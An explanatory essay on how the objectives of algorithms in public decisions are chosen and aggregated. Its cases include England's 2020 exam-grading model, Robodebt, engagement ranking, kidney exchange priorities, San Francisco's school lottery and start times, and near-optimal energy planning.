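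Schools submitted a grade and a rank for each student in each subject. To stop teachers from inflating results, Ofqual used a statistical model. For most subjects, the model took a school's results from previous years, adjusted them for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and calculated how many of each grade the school should get. Students then received those grades in rank order.

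Suppose a school's record implies one A in chemistry, but two of this year's students would have earned one. The student the school ranks second gets a B, however good her work is. The model may predict the school's overall results quite well and still be wrong about her, because it bases her grade on what students at her school usually did rather than on what she could do.

Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set of emails released under freedom-of-information law, includes a warning that the model ignored a school's recent trajectory and would "significantly penalise fast-improving schools". The writer also asks what support students would get if the model lowered many results, so the message seems to predate the results.

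A-level students, most of them 18 and waiting for university places, got their grades on 13 August. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model within days. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student then received the higher of the school's grade and the model's. TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* reports that two-thirds of students had at least one A-level result upgraded. Nobody can know how many of the model's grades were wrong, because the students never sat the exams.

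The evidence that the model favoured richer students is less clear than the protests suggested. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* shows similar overall adjustments for all groups. At A and A*, the model's results differed more from the schools' for better-off students, and at lower grades the pattern was reversed. But this is the regulator's analysis of its own model, and group averages can hide what happened to an outstanding student at a school with a poor record.

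The remedy had a drawback too, because the schools' grades were on average about half a grade higher than those of previous years. TeachingTimes notes, however, that most relationships between grades and the characteristics of schools and students stayed stable. Teachers may have estimated what each student could achieve on a good day, but some students have a bad day in a real exam. England returned to exams in 2022, so it no longer needed either target.

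### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation, with no optimisation or prediction, but it too had the wrong target, and it did more damage than the other cases here.

Under Australian law, a person's welfare payment for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the government began a scheme to recover overpayments going back to 2010. It relied heavily on income averaging, which took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that this method was inaccurate.

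In an invented example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her A$13,000 income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$500 in every fortnight for which she claimed.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. According to Austaxpolicy, the government's own data showed that only about 5 percent of people with earnings on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over a financial year, and less than 3 percent of those on youth payments did. Of the people whose incomes varied, more than 80 percent had periods when they earned over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

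Before Robodebt, compliance officers could catch such errors. According to a passage from the commission's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, they spoke to the recipient, examined the file and, where necessary, demanded information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients received an income figure and had to disprove it. If they did not, the system automatically raised a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that people often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, though the department had the power to obtain these records itself. One casual worker told a parliamentary committee that handing over payslips made no difference.

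The people who received false debts knew something was wrong, but it took a court case to stop the scheme. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government agreed to an order that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. By then, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme had run for almost four and a half years and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Of those, 381,000 people actually paid a total of more than A$750 million, according to The New Daily (2023).

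In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled or refunded debts. The scheme's promoters had expected it to recover A$1.7 billion. The newspaper also reports links between the scheme and several suicides, and the commission's finding that officials pressed ahead despite knowing that the scheme was unlawful. The wrong target therefore only partly explains Robodebt. Averaging produced the false debts, but they continued for years because people in charge chose to keep collecting them.

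### Ranking by engagement

A social media company cannot easily ask its users what they think of every post, but it can record what they click, share and like. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) write in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that most platforms rank posts by how much of this engagement they expect each to get. The assumption is that people engage with what they value.

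Milli and colleagues fixed their methods in advance, then compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each user with those the same user would have seen in reverse-chronological order. The algorithm showed people more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards political opponents, and users reported that this material made them feel worse. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

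How well engagement measures interest can depend on the subject. Tulane University's *Rage clicks*, which describes a separate study, reports that people who engage with posts about sport or fashion are usually interested in them, but that political engagement often comes from anger. Many of the comments on Kamala Harris's account on X (formerly Twitter) appeared to come from opponents who would probably rather not follow her. An algorithm that counts each angry reply as a sign of interest will find more posts like the one that provoked it.

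Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets by how much users said they wanted to see them. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, where people hear mostly from their own side. Pandey and Milli, two of the researchers, caution that they had only twenty tweets for each user, ten of them picked by the engagement algorithm. Users might welcome polite tweets from political opponents, but the twenty may not have included any.

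Stated preferences are therefore a better target for individual users but possibly a worse one for society, which may be worse off if everyone avoids the other party, even if each user is happy to do so. The researchers recommend balancing engagement, stated preferences and wider social effects, but the experiment cannot determine what the balance should be. It also tested only a small set of tweets, so it does not show how people would behave after months with a different feed.

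The researchers released their first version in 2023, so their findings do not describe how X ranks posts today, but their 2025 article still describes engagement as the industry's typical target. One likely reason is that engagement keeps people on a platform, which benefits its owner. The health-cost target was probably a mistake for the hospital as well as the patients, but a platform may lose money by correcting its target.

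### The case against predictive optimisation

Obermeyer's team changed one target and fixed most of the problem they had found. Wang and colleagues argue that such repairs will not be enough for many decisions. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then deciding about that person based on the prediction. One example is a college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades. The term does not cover a college that requires a minimum test score or one that uses software to imitate admissions officers' past choices.

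The definition explicitly excludes hand-written welfare rules, so it excludes Robodebt. Engagement ranking fits the definition poorly because it mainly decides which posts to show, and the exam model fits poorly because it applied a formula to schools' past results. The health-cost score fits exactly.

To make their case, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples and chose eight important ones that were still in use. These include COMPAS, which American courts use to assess defendants, and a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They then assessed each of the eight against seven objections:

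- **A good prediction may not identify a good decision.** A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring will not keep her. Simple reminders help defendants turn up to court, but a score for the risk of absence does not reveal this.
- **The target differs from the goal.** Courts care about crime, but developers can observe only arrests, which also depend on where the police look.
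- **The training data differ from the cases the tool will meet.** One hospital model learned that asthma patients had a low risk of readmission. They did, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care.
- **People's lives are hard to predict.** COMPAS can use 137 pieces of information about a defendant, yet a simple formula with two does about as well.
- **Different measures of fairness conflict.** If two groups are re-arrested at different rates, a score that means the same thing for both will generally produce more false alarms in one of them.
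- **Proper appeals are expensive.** Explaining and reviewing decisions uses up some of the money that automation was supposed to save.
- **People change their behaviour to suit the score.** A proposal to give kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life failed partly because it could have rewarded younger patients for neglecting their kidneys.

Developers can address several of these problems individually. For example, they could run experiments to learn which interventions help, but the results might take years. The tool would then lose the speed and low cost that made it attractive. This is why Wang and colleagues say predictive optimisation fails on its own terms of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

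They want people to presume that such systems are illegitimate until the developer answers 27 questions about the objections, but they do not call for a ban. At present, critics have to prove harm one system at a time. The standard should be higher for governments than for businesses, and higher for systems that impose burdens than for those that offer opportunities, so a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday has little to justify.

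A college could instead hold a lottery among all qualified applicants and at least be honest about how little anyone can predict. American officials used broad categories such as age and occupation to decide who got COVID-19 vaccines first. A personal risk score might have more precisely identified the people most likely to die, but people could understand the categories, plan around them and argue about whether health workers deserved to go first.

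The evidence for such a sweeping presumption is uneven. Wang and colleagues find some support for all seven objections in all eight cases, but more than half of the 56 judgments, including all seven for a life-insurance tool, rest on partial evidence, such as studies of similar tools or their own reasoning. They plausibly attribute much of this to companies' secrecy, but secrecy does not show that an objection is correct. A larger problem is that they do not apply the same seven objections to the judges, case workers and recruiters whom the tools assist or replace.

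### Do people have hidden targets too?

An official who decides without an algorithm also has a goal, but may never have to state it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that it does not require anyone to set out their goals. They also discuss work by Johnson and Zhang, who defend prediction as an alternative to traditional bureaucratic rules. Officials rarely test whether such rules achieve their purpose, and a well-organised interest group can get its members added to the list of people who qualify.

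The cases above support this reply. England's teachers gave grades about half a grade higher than in earlier years, and nobody can say exactly what they were estimating. The doctors who reviewed the health-cost scores left almost all of the disparity in place. Researchers could run the same patients through three different targets and count the black patients in each group, but nobody could test the doctors that way. Obermeyer drew a similar lesson in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. He said the study was not meant to discourage AI in health care, and he wanted developers to audit their products before using them on patients.

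The two sides also disagree about hip and knee replacements. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed using predictions to avoid operating on patients who would die within a year and gain little from surgery. They estimated that giving the riskiest 10 percent of patients' operations to others would avert 10,512 futile surgeries but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues object that this means nearly four mistakes for every success, and that nobody asked patients whether they would accept it. The objection about consent is fair, but the count leaves out the patients who would receive those operations instead of waiting, as they do under the existing system.

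Wang and colleagues point out that there are options besides a complex model and an unaided official. They cite research in which simple formulas that a person can work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. People can inspect every part of such a formula, including its explicit target.

Outsiders often cannot carry out the audits that defenders of algorithms have in mind. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, published an audit in 2020 but made readers agree not to share its contents. Obermeyer and colleagues call their access to a commercial algorithm's data and objective a rare opportunity.

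A wrong target may stay in use for years even when anyone can inspect it. Robodebt's calculation was simple enough to check with a pocket calculator, but it lasted from 2015 to 2019. The far more complicated exam model lasted less than a week after students saw their A-level results. The students got their grades on the same day and could protest together, while welfare recipients got their debts one at a time and had to dispute them alone.

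This makes Wang and colleagues' proposal to shift the burden of proof more persuasive than their general case against prediction. Without that shift, a bad target may last until someone outside gets the data or wins in court. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a group of 35 researchers that includes all four critics, still describe many automated decision systems as designed to solve prediction problems. A better target and a regular audit may be enough for a score used to offer patients extra nursing, but it seems reasonable to demand the evidence before using a score that helps keep people in jail before trial.

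## Whose values should the objective express, and can they be written down?

The maker of the health-cost software chose its new target with a team of researchers. A community that wants an objective function to express its own values has more to do. It must decide who counts as a member, find out what those people want, turn their wants into quantities a computer can measure, weight the quantities, and combine the answers of people who disagree. Each of these steps can leave out some of what people want.

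Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, took a Pittsburgh charity through all of these steps. 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and caterers. For each donation, a dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and tended to pick recipients that came easily to mind. As a result, 20 percent of the recipients got 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its staff did not know how to balance a recipient's need against the length of the volunteer's drive.

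### Who counts, and what do they want?

The researchers recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (a couple who took part together counted as one) and six donors. Nearly all were white. None of the clients who ate the food took part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought that people who had never seen how the service worked would struggle to judge its trade-offs. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, so the clients influenced the formula only through other people's ideas of what they needed.

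Participants expressed their values in two ways. First, each spent an hour comparing 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and choosing which should get a donation. A machine-learning program then found the weights that best reproduced those choices. Later, 15 of the participants wrote their own scoring rules, with points for each factor. They then compared the two models without knowing which was which, looked at the cases where the models disagreed, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

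The two methods could draw different values from the same person. One staff member's written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared pairs, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She kept the learned model because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. A shelter director kept his written rules because he believed policy should follow principles, even though they predicted only 76 percent of his answers to a fresh set of pairs and the learned model predicted 90 percent. The accuracy figures can't settle which of the two people was right, because they measure how well a model matches a person's choices, and the director did not trust his own.

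The researchers then turned these values into measurements. They kept the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data, such as travel time, the size of the organisation, how recently it had received food, and the poverty rate where its clients lived. The poverty rate is a proxy, and it understates the need of a poor family in a comfortable neighbourhood. Other knowledge was never captured as data. One staff member pointed out that a computer would not know that someone at a particular site loved peaches and would bake them into pies.

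### Why majority voting can go in circles

Even perfect measurements don't resolve disagreements between people. In an invented example, a town must choose one of three school timetables, and three groups of equal size score each timetable from 0 to 10.

| Group | Late start for teenagers | No change | Fewest buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families of teenagers | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Families of young children | 0 | 10 | 7 |
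| Other taxpayers | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 17 |

Suppose the town ignores the scores and holds majority votes between pairs of plans. Families of teenagers and other taxpayers prefer the late start to no change, so the late start wins by two groups to one. The fewest buses loses to no change and beats the late start, both by the same margin. Whichever plan the town adopts, two-thirds of its residents would vote to replace it. If the council puts two plans to a vote and then matches the winner against the third, the plan that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes decides the outcome.

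In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting method cannot remove every difficulty of this kind. His theorem concerns methods that take people's rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, and always produce a consistent ranking for the group. He asked for three further properties:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of Z.
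- No single person's ranking always prevails.

No method has all three.

Fair collective decisions are still possible, because cycles can happen but often don't. If one school were choosing its start time, and each family liked a time less the further it was from their favourite, the median favourite would beat every other time in a majority vote. Timetables for a whole city can't be ordered along a single line like this, so cycles can arise more easily.

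Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the strength of people's preferences. In the table, the option with the fewest buses has the highest total, and ranking options by their totals cannot produce a cycle. But adding the scores assumes that a 10 from one group means the same as a 10 from another. If the town counted the scores from families of teenagers one and a half times, because lost sleep does more harm than a higher tax bill, the late start would win with 21. An objective function avoids Arrow's problem by comparing how much different people care, so someone has to decide how to make that comparison.

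### How the food charity combined its models

Lee and colleagues combined rankings using the Borda rule. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients. With m recipients, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second and none to its last, and the recipient with the most total points ranks first. In the invented town, the three plans would tie with three points each.

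The Borda rule lacks the second of Arrow's properties. In the researchers' example, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option b wins with three points, while a gets two and c gets one. If c drops out, a and b tie. At the charity, a food pantry that closes early could therefore change which of two other pantries gets a delivery. This seems tolerable for a service that makes dozens of such decisions a day.

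A voter can sometimes help their favorite option win under the Borda rule by ranking a strong rival last. The researchers had not tested whether this would be a problem for the charity, but they think it unlikely, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations and its owner could hardly foresee the effect of lying.

All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Since there were only three staff members, each of their models had about five times as many votes as the model of a recipient's representative. Participants thought the staff knew the whole operation best, which is a reasonable argument for giving them influence. But combining the participants' opinions on how to weight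 the votes also requires a rule, and the researchers chose to take the average.

They tested the combined algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers' choices | Combined algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
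| Median poverty rate where clients live | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, including distance, so the dispatchers had not been trading fairness for shorter drives. They were busy and relied on memory, which left inefficiencies that an algorithm could remove. The test therefore shows little about how well the formula would handle a real conflict between need and distance. It was also a simulation that applied only some of the practical limits dispatchers faced, so it may overstate the algorithm's advantage.

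### Public priorities for kidney exchange

The stakes are higher in kidney exchange. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is not a medical match. Two such patients can swap donors, and exchanges use algorithms to find the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants. When several combinations allow the same number, the exchange needs a way to choose which patients to include. Committees have typically decided which patients take priority.

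Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public instead. In a first online survey, people said which patient characteristics should and should not affect priority. The researchers then made up eight patients, each young or old, a light or heavy drinker, and either otherwise healthy or with a history of cancer. In a second survey, people chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney.

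A standard statistical model turned the choices into a weight, w, for each type of patient:

chance that people choose patient A over patient B = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

If 80 of 100 people choose patient A over patient B, A's weight is four times B's. The weights are the same whether those 80 people each think A has a slightly better claim or an overwhelming one. The weights record how widely people agree, but an algorithm that adds them up treats them as if they measured how much each patient's transplant is worth.

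To limit the damage this could do, the researchers designed their algorithm to first find the largest possible number of transplants and use the weights only to choose among the combinations that reach it. Public disapproval of heavy drinking can therefore affect who gets a kidney, but not how many people do. In simulations, the weights clearly changed which types of patients received transplants. The exact values of the weights hardly mattered as long as the order of the eight types stayed the same. This is reassuring because the weights are crude.

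A single set of weights also hides disagreement. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) proposes that each time the algorithm matches patients, it draw a set of preferences at random from the range that people hold, so that minority views sometimes prevail.

Neither method settles whether the public's views deserve this influence. People who give lower priority to heavy drinkers may be making a medical judgment or punishing patients for how they live. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting participation to principles that everyone could accept, but somebody must then decide which principles those are.

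### San Francisco's school lottery

Since 2011, San Francisco families have been able to state their preferences in full by ranking as many of the city's public elementary schools as they like. An algorithm with excellent mathematical properties has combined the rankings and assigned the places. The district wanted this system to reduce racial segregation, give every child fair access to good schools, and make the process transparent. By 2018 its board had found that segregation had increased and parents were unhappy, and it voted to design a new system.

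The algorithm is a version of Top Trading Cycles. Each child points to the school their family likes best, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. Siblings of current pupils come first, followed by children from areas where test scores are lowest. These links always form at least one loop. For example, Ana may have the highest priority at the school Ben wants, while Ben has the highest priority at the school Ana wants. The algorithm gives every child in a loop a place at the school they point to, removes those children and places, and repeats the process with the children and places that are left.

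The method is *strategy-proof*, which means no family can get a better school by lying about its preferences. Each child gets their favourite among the schools that still have places, and no change to the family's list can free a place that went to someone in an earlier loop.

*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) draws on interviews with 13 parents, online discussions and 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. The theory assumes that families know what they want and trust the procedure, but parents had to choose from 72 programmes, and one compared the school tours to a full-time job. None of the 13 felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Many parents believed it was mostly random, though it uses chance only to break ties, and they swapped contradictory tips for beating it.

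The algorithm also performed well on its own objective without producing equal access. Among children with priority because of where they lived, 96 percent got their first choice, compared with 58 percent of other children. But the children with priority attended schools where an average of 45 percent of third-graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57 percent at other children's schools. The priority probably helped, because the figure for the schools in their own neighbourhoods was only 32 percent. But it did not help families get a child across the city each morning. One mother without a car ruled out a school three blocks uphill because she could not get a kindergartner with special needs there in the rain.

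Families' preferences also differed by race and income, so an algorithm designed to satisfy them reproduced those divisions. The district had a wrong target, in the sense used earlier, because it wanted integrated schools but optimised for individual choices.

Some of the evidence is weaker. Families without the neighbourhood priority ranked 11.6 schools on average, compared with 5.5 for those with it, and the researchers suggest that better-off families may have been trying to game the system. But an honest family should also list every school it finds acceptable, and a family that is almost certain to get its first choice has little reason to list many. The researchers also acknowledge that they interviewed few low-income parents, the group the district most wanted to help.

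### What has replaced the lottery?

SFUSD has not yet replaced its school lottery. Its *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* lists 12 community workshops and a set of simulations by Stanford researchers that preceded a new plan in 2020. Under that plan, families would apply only to schools within their own zone. KALW's *San Francisco School Board Votes To Change Elementary School Assignment Policy* (2020) reports that the plan aimed to integrate schools and tie them more closely to their communities. The district delayed the plan, first because of the pandemic and then because of a dispute over school closures, according to The Frisc's *SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again*.

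On 13 October 2026 the board chose a different system, which SFUSD (2026) describes as a direction and not yet a final policy. Every family would have a guaranteed place at a school near home and could still apply to citywide options such as language programmes. The final vote is due on 13 April 2027. The new system would start with children who enrol for 2028–29, and the lottery continues until then.

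The San Francisco school board voted five to two for an enrollment plan that would meet fewer families' needs than an alternative. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports on a district survey with nearly 3,000 respondents. The chosen plan would meet the needs of 48 percent, while letting families apply to any school with free places would have met the needs of 72 percent. Members in the majority argued that open choice favours families with the time to work the system, while schools in poorer neighbourhoods lose pupils and resources.

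A serious argument against simply adding up preferences is that each family may be better off with a way out of its local school, even if the departures make that school worse for everyone who stays. A survey of families' own needs will not detect this harm.

Yet the argument depends on the district improving the schools that children can no longer leave. In KALW's *The end of the San Francisco enrollment lottery* (2026), a mother from the city's southeast, who takes her child to a school elsewhere on two buses, tells listeners not to hold their breath. The district still has to decide the boundaries, the tie-breaking rules and how much money each school will get. In *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (2026), Boehm reports that many families doubt the overhaul will work.

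*Algorithmic School Assignment, Neoliberalism, and the Meaning of Fairness*, a study presented in August 2026, finds from surveys and interviews in the same district that parents differ both in what they mean by fairness and in how fair they think the process is. When families rank the schools themselves, they can become more willing to accept the result, but the schools remain as unequal as before.

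### When people agree on the values

Wikipedia's editors had a less divisive problem. Wikipedia uses a service called ORES, which predicts whether an edit is damaging and how good an article is. Volunteer programmers build these predictions into tools that help editors find and undo vandalism. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 people with a stake in ORES for *Keeping Community in the Loop*, including editors, programmers, researchers and staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it.

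The researchers had expected these groups to emphasise different values, but found no obvious conflict. All the groups wanted the service to reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave final judgment to people, suit different ways of working, encourage a wide range of editors, and help people and algorithms earn trust.

The values themselves conflicted. A tool that flags more edits catches more vandalism and saves experienced editors time, but it also flags more good edits by beginners. Earlier research found that many newcomers left after automated tools rudely reversed their first contributions. People can agree that saving effort and welcoming newcomers both matter without knowing how many discouraged newcomers an hour of saved work is worth.

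ORES supplies only predictions, which partly avoids the question of whose values to express. Its creator wanted other people to experiment with their own tools, so one group of editors can act on a score that another group ignores.

Newcomers were especially hard to recruit for the study, which leaves a gap because mistaken reversals hurt them most. ORES's creator was both an interviewee and a co-author, but he did not help analyse the interviews or write up the results.

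### Aggregating values for language models

Developers of language models have to combine the values of far more people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a single reward model on many people's comparisons of answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that when people disagree for reasons the reward model has no data about, this training in effect combines their preferences by the Borda rule. Unlike the food charity, which discussed its voting rule with the people it affected, many developers probably did not realise they were using one.

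Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the average satisfaction of users under different training methods with the best that any model could achieve. When users' preferences differ, the standard methods can fall very far short of that best in the worst case. A method that trains the model to win at least half of people's comparisons against any rival has a much better guarantee. These proofs concern worst cases, so they do not show how dissatisfied the users of any actual model are.

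In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from different countries judge answers from its models, and it compared their judgments with its written rules for how the models should behave. The company made the final decisions, changing some rules as a result and declining to change others.

### Can values be written down well enough?

Supporters of explicit objectives can concede that every formula leaves something out, since unaided judgment does too. When employees of 412 Food Rescue compared their models, they found that some favoured large organisations and others medium-sized ones. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. She learned otherwise from the volunteers' models, and realised that she usually heard only from those who complained. Writing values down exposed mistakes that years of working together had not, and the charity could then correct the weights.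 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that regular updates can make up for an incomplete proxy supports the same approach.

One objection is that some values have no common scale. Suppose a mother cannot say whether an extra hour of sleep for her teenager is better or worse than an extra hour in the afternoon with her seven-year-old. If the two were equally good, adding five minutes of sleep would make the sleep the better option. But she may still be unable to choose. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of *incommensurable* options in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A single score cannot represent this pattern, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

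A planner can partly accommodate her by using a range of weights. The planner can discard plans that lose under every weight in the range, and people can openly use their own judgment to choose among the rest. This leaves fewer plans to compare, but it doesn't make the hardest comparisons any easier.

A more damaging objection is that people may not have settled values to report. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people who should get a kidney, putting the same questions to them ten times over two weeks. On controversial cases, their answers changed about 10 to 18 percent of the time. The staff member at the food charity gave different priorities depending on whether she was writing rules or comparing recipients. Many families in Boston seem to have realised how much they valued their routines only when they saw the new timetable.

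Most answers in the kidney study stayed the same, so it still makes sense to ask people what they value. Because some answers changed, it also makes sense to show people the likely results before asking, and to ask again afterwards. How well that works depends on how easily a community can change its mind. A food charity could adjust its weights one week and look at where the donations went the next. San Francisco's board voted to redesign its school assignment system in December 2018, but the first children will not enrol under the new system until the 2028–29 school year.

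## Can people change the solution before it becomes the decision?

Boston families saw the new school timetable only after the district had chosen it. Planners can avoid this by showing people a range of good solutions while the choice is still open. These are usually *near-optimal solutions*, which score within a stated margin of the optimum. Two near-optimal timetables may cost a district almost the same but give a particular family very different school start times.

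### From one optimum to many options

In an invented example, a town needs ten units of energy. Wind costs 100 per unit, solar 104 and imported fuel 115. The town's planners first compute the optimum, which is ten units of wind at a total cost of 1,000. They then decide how much extra the town could pay for a design that people like better. If s is this margin, a design is near-optimal when

cost of the design ≤ (1 + s) × lowest possible cost

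With a margin of 5 percent, the town can consider any design that costs up to 1,050.

To find designs that really differ, the planners treat this budget as a constraint and give the algorithm a new objective. They might ask it to use as little wind as possible, which produces ten units of solar. If they then penalise both wind and solar, they get a design with as much imported fuel as the budget allows. Residents look through the results, and one points out that more than four units of wind would mean turbines on the hill above the harbour. The planners add a limit of four units and minimise the cost again.

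| Design | Wind | Solar | Fuel | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| As little wind as possible | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1,040 |
| As much fuel as possible (in whole units) | 7 | 0 | 3 | 1,045 |
| Cheapest with at most four units of wind | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1,024 |

Residents now know that keeping the hill clear would add 2.4 percent to the cost, and they can decide whether the view is worth it. Nobody had to put a price on the view in advance, or even remember to mention it.

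Engineers call the search for varied near-optimal solutions *modelling to generate alternatives*, or MGA. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2024) dates it to the late 1970s. According to *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025), the method's developers wanted to help with complex public problems that nobody could define completely, and they recognised that citizens might disagree about the goals as well as the means. Planners have since used MGA for land, water and farming, and a 1990 project added an interactive screen for scheduling airlines. But few researchers have shown the alternatives to the people who would live with the result.

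### Why do such different solutions cost nearly the same?

In the invented town, wind is only 4 percent cheaper than solar, yet the optimum contains no solar, because an algorithm that minimises cost uses only the cheapest source, however small its advantage. The prices are also forecasts, and if solar turned out 5 percent cheaper than expected, the all-solar design would be the optimum. Lombardi and Pfenninger make this point about national energy models, where many of the designs that cost minimisation leaves out are only marginally more expensive, or differ in cost by less than the uncertainty in the estimates.

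The number of separate choices matters too. Suppose that each of 20 schools has a second-best start time that would add 0.5 percent to the district's bus bill, and that these costs add up. A 5 percent margin lets the district move up to ten schools, giving it 616,666 possible timetables. Even a 1 percent margin leaves 211. Real costs don't add up so neatly, because schools share buses, but a large timetabling problem still tends to have many good answers.

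Tight constraints can remove this abundance. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe their work on the school zones that San Francisco planned in 2020. The district wanted each zone to have balanced numbers of pupils and seats, and a similar mix of race and income. No possible map met all of the district's ideal constraints, which included exact racial balance. Officials had to relax at least one, but they often could not say how much imbalance they would accept until they saw what they would gain in return. So the researchers alternated between drawing maps and discussing them with district staff.

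Only the plans with six or seven large zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students in them. A plan with 18 small zones, however, put many more children within half a mile of their school. Exploring the maps helped people see this trade-off but could not remove it, and the school board has since chosen a different approach.

### San Francisco's start times

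San Francisco's schools had more success with their timetable. Before the pandemic they started at 19 different times, and a new state law required middle and high schools to start later by July 2022. In December 2020 the district's chief of operations contacted Arthur Delarue, who had worked on Boston's timetable as a PhD student. An account by UVA Darden, the University of Virginia business school where Delarue teaches, describes what he and his colleagues did differently in San Francisco.

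Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin, another member of the Boston team, set out the method in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2025). In an earlier abstract of the paper, Lian describes a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Policymakers understand the goals and constraints but cannot solve the optimisation problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know enough about the goals, so each group keeps having to wait for the other. Using a simple mathematical model of this back-and-forth, the team concluded that reducing the two groups' dependence on each other helps more than making either group work faster.

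So the researchers made a tool that officials could use on their own. They replaced the detailed calculation of bus costs with a much simpler approximation, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. They also narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good timetables and connected these to a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes to add constraints, and the spreadsheet returned the best timetables that met them. Delarue says the team was looking for solutions that were "good enough" and would not far exceed the bus budget.

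By April 2021 the district had a timetable in which every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together, a goal unrelated to busing. Delarue and his colleagues call this the first optimisation-driven change of school start times in the United States. They report that it covered all 133 schools and saves more than $5 million a year.

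The district itself reported more modest changes. SFUSD (2021) said 48 schools would keep their existing start times and only 15 would move by an hour or more. It expected to save about $3 million a year, because start times 50 minutes apart would allow each bus to serve three schools. A district can adopt three evenly spaced start times without an interactive tool, so it is unclear how much of the saving, whichever figure is right, came from letting officials explore schedules with one.

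### Did families like the result?

INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary-school families and staff, a majority approved of the changes. The 28,000 figure is probably the number of people the district invited, because Patel's *Surprise?* (2023), a student research project, analyzes 6,304 responses to the survey. The average rating was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), slightly better than neutral.

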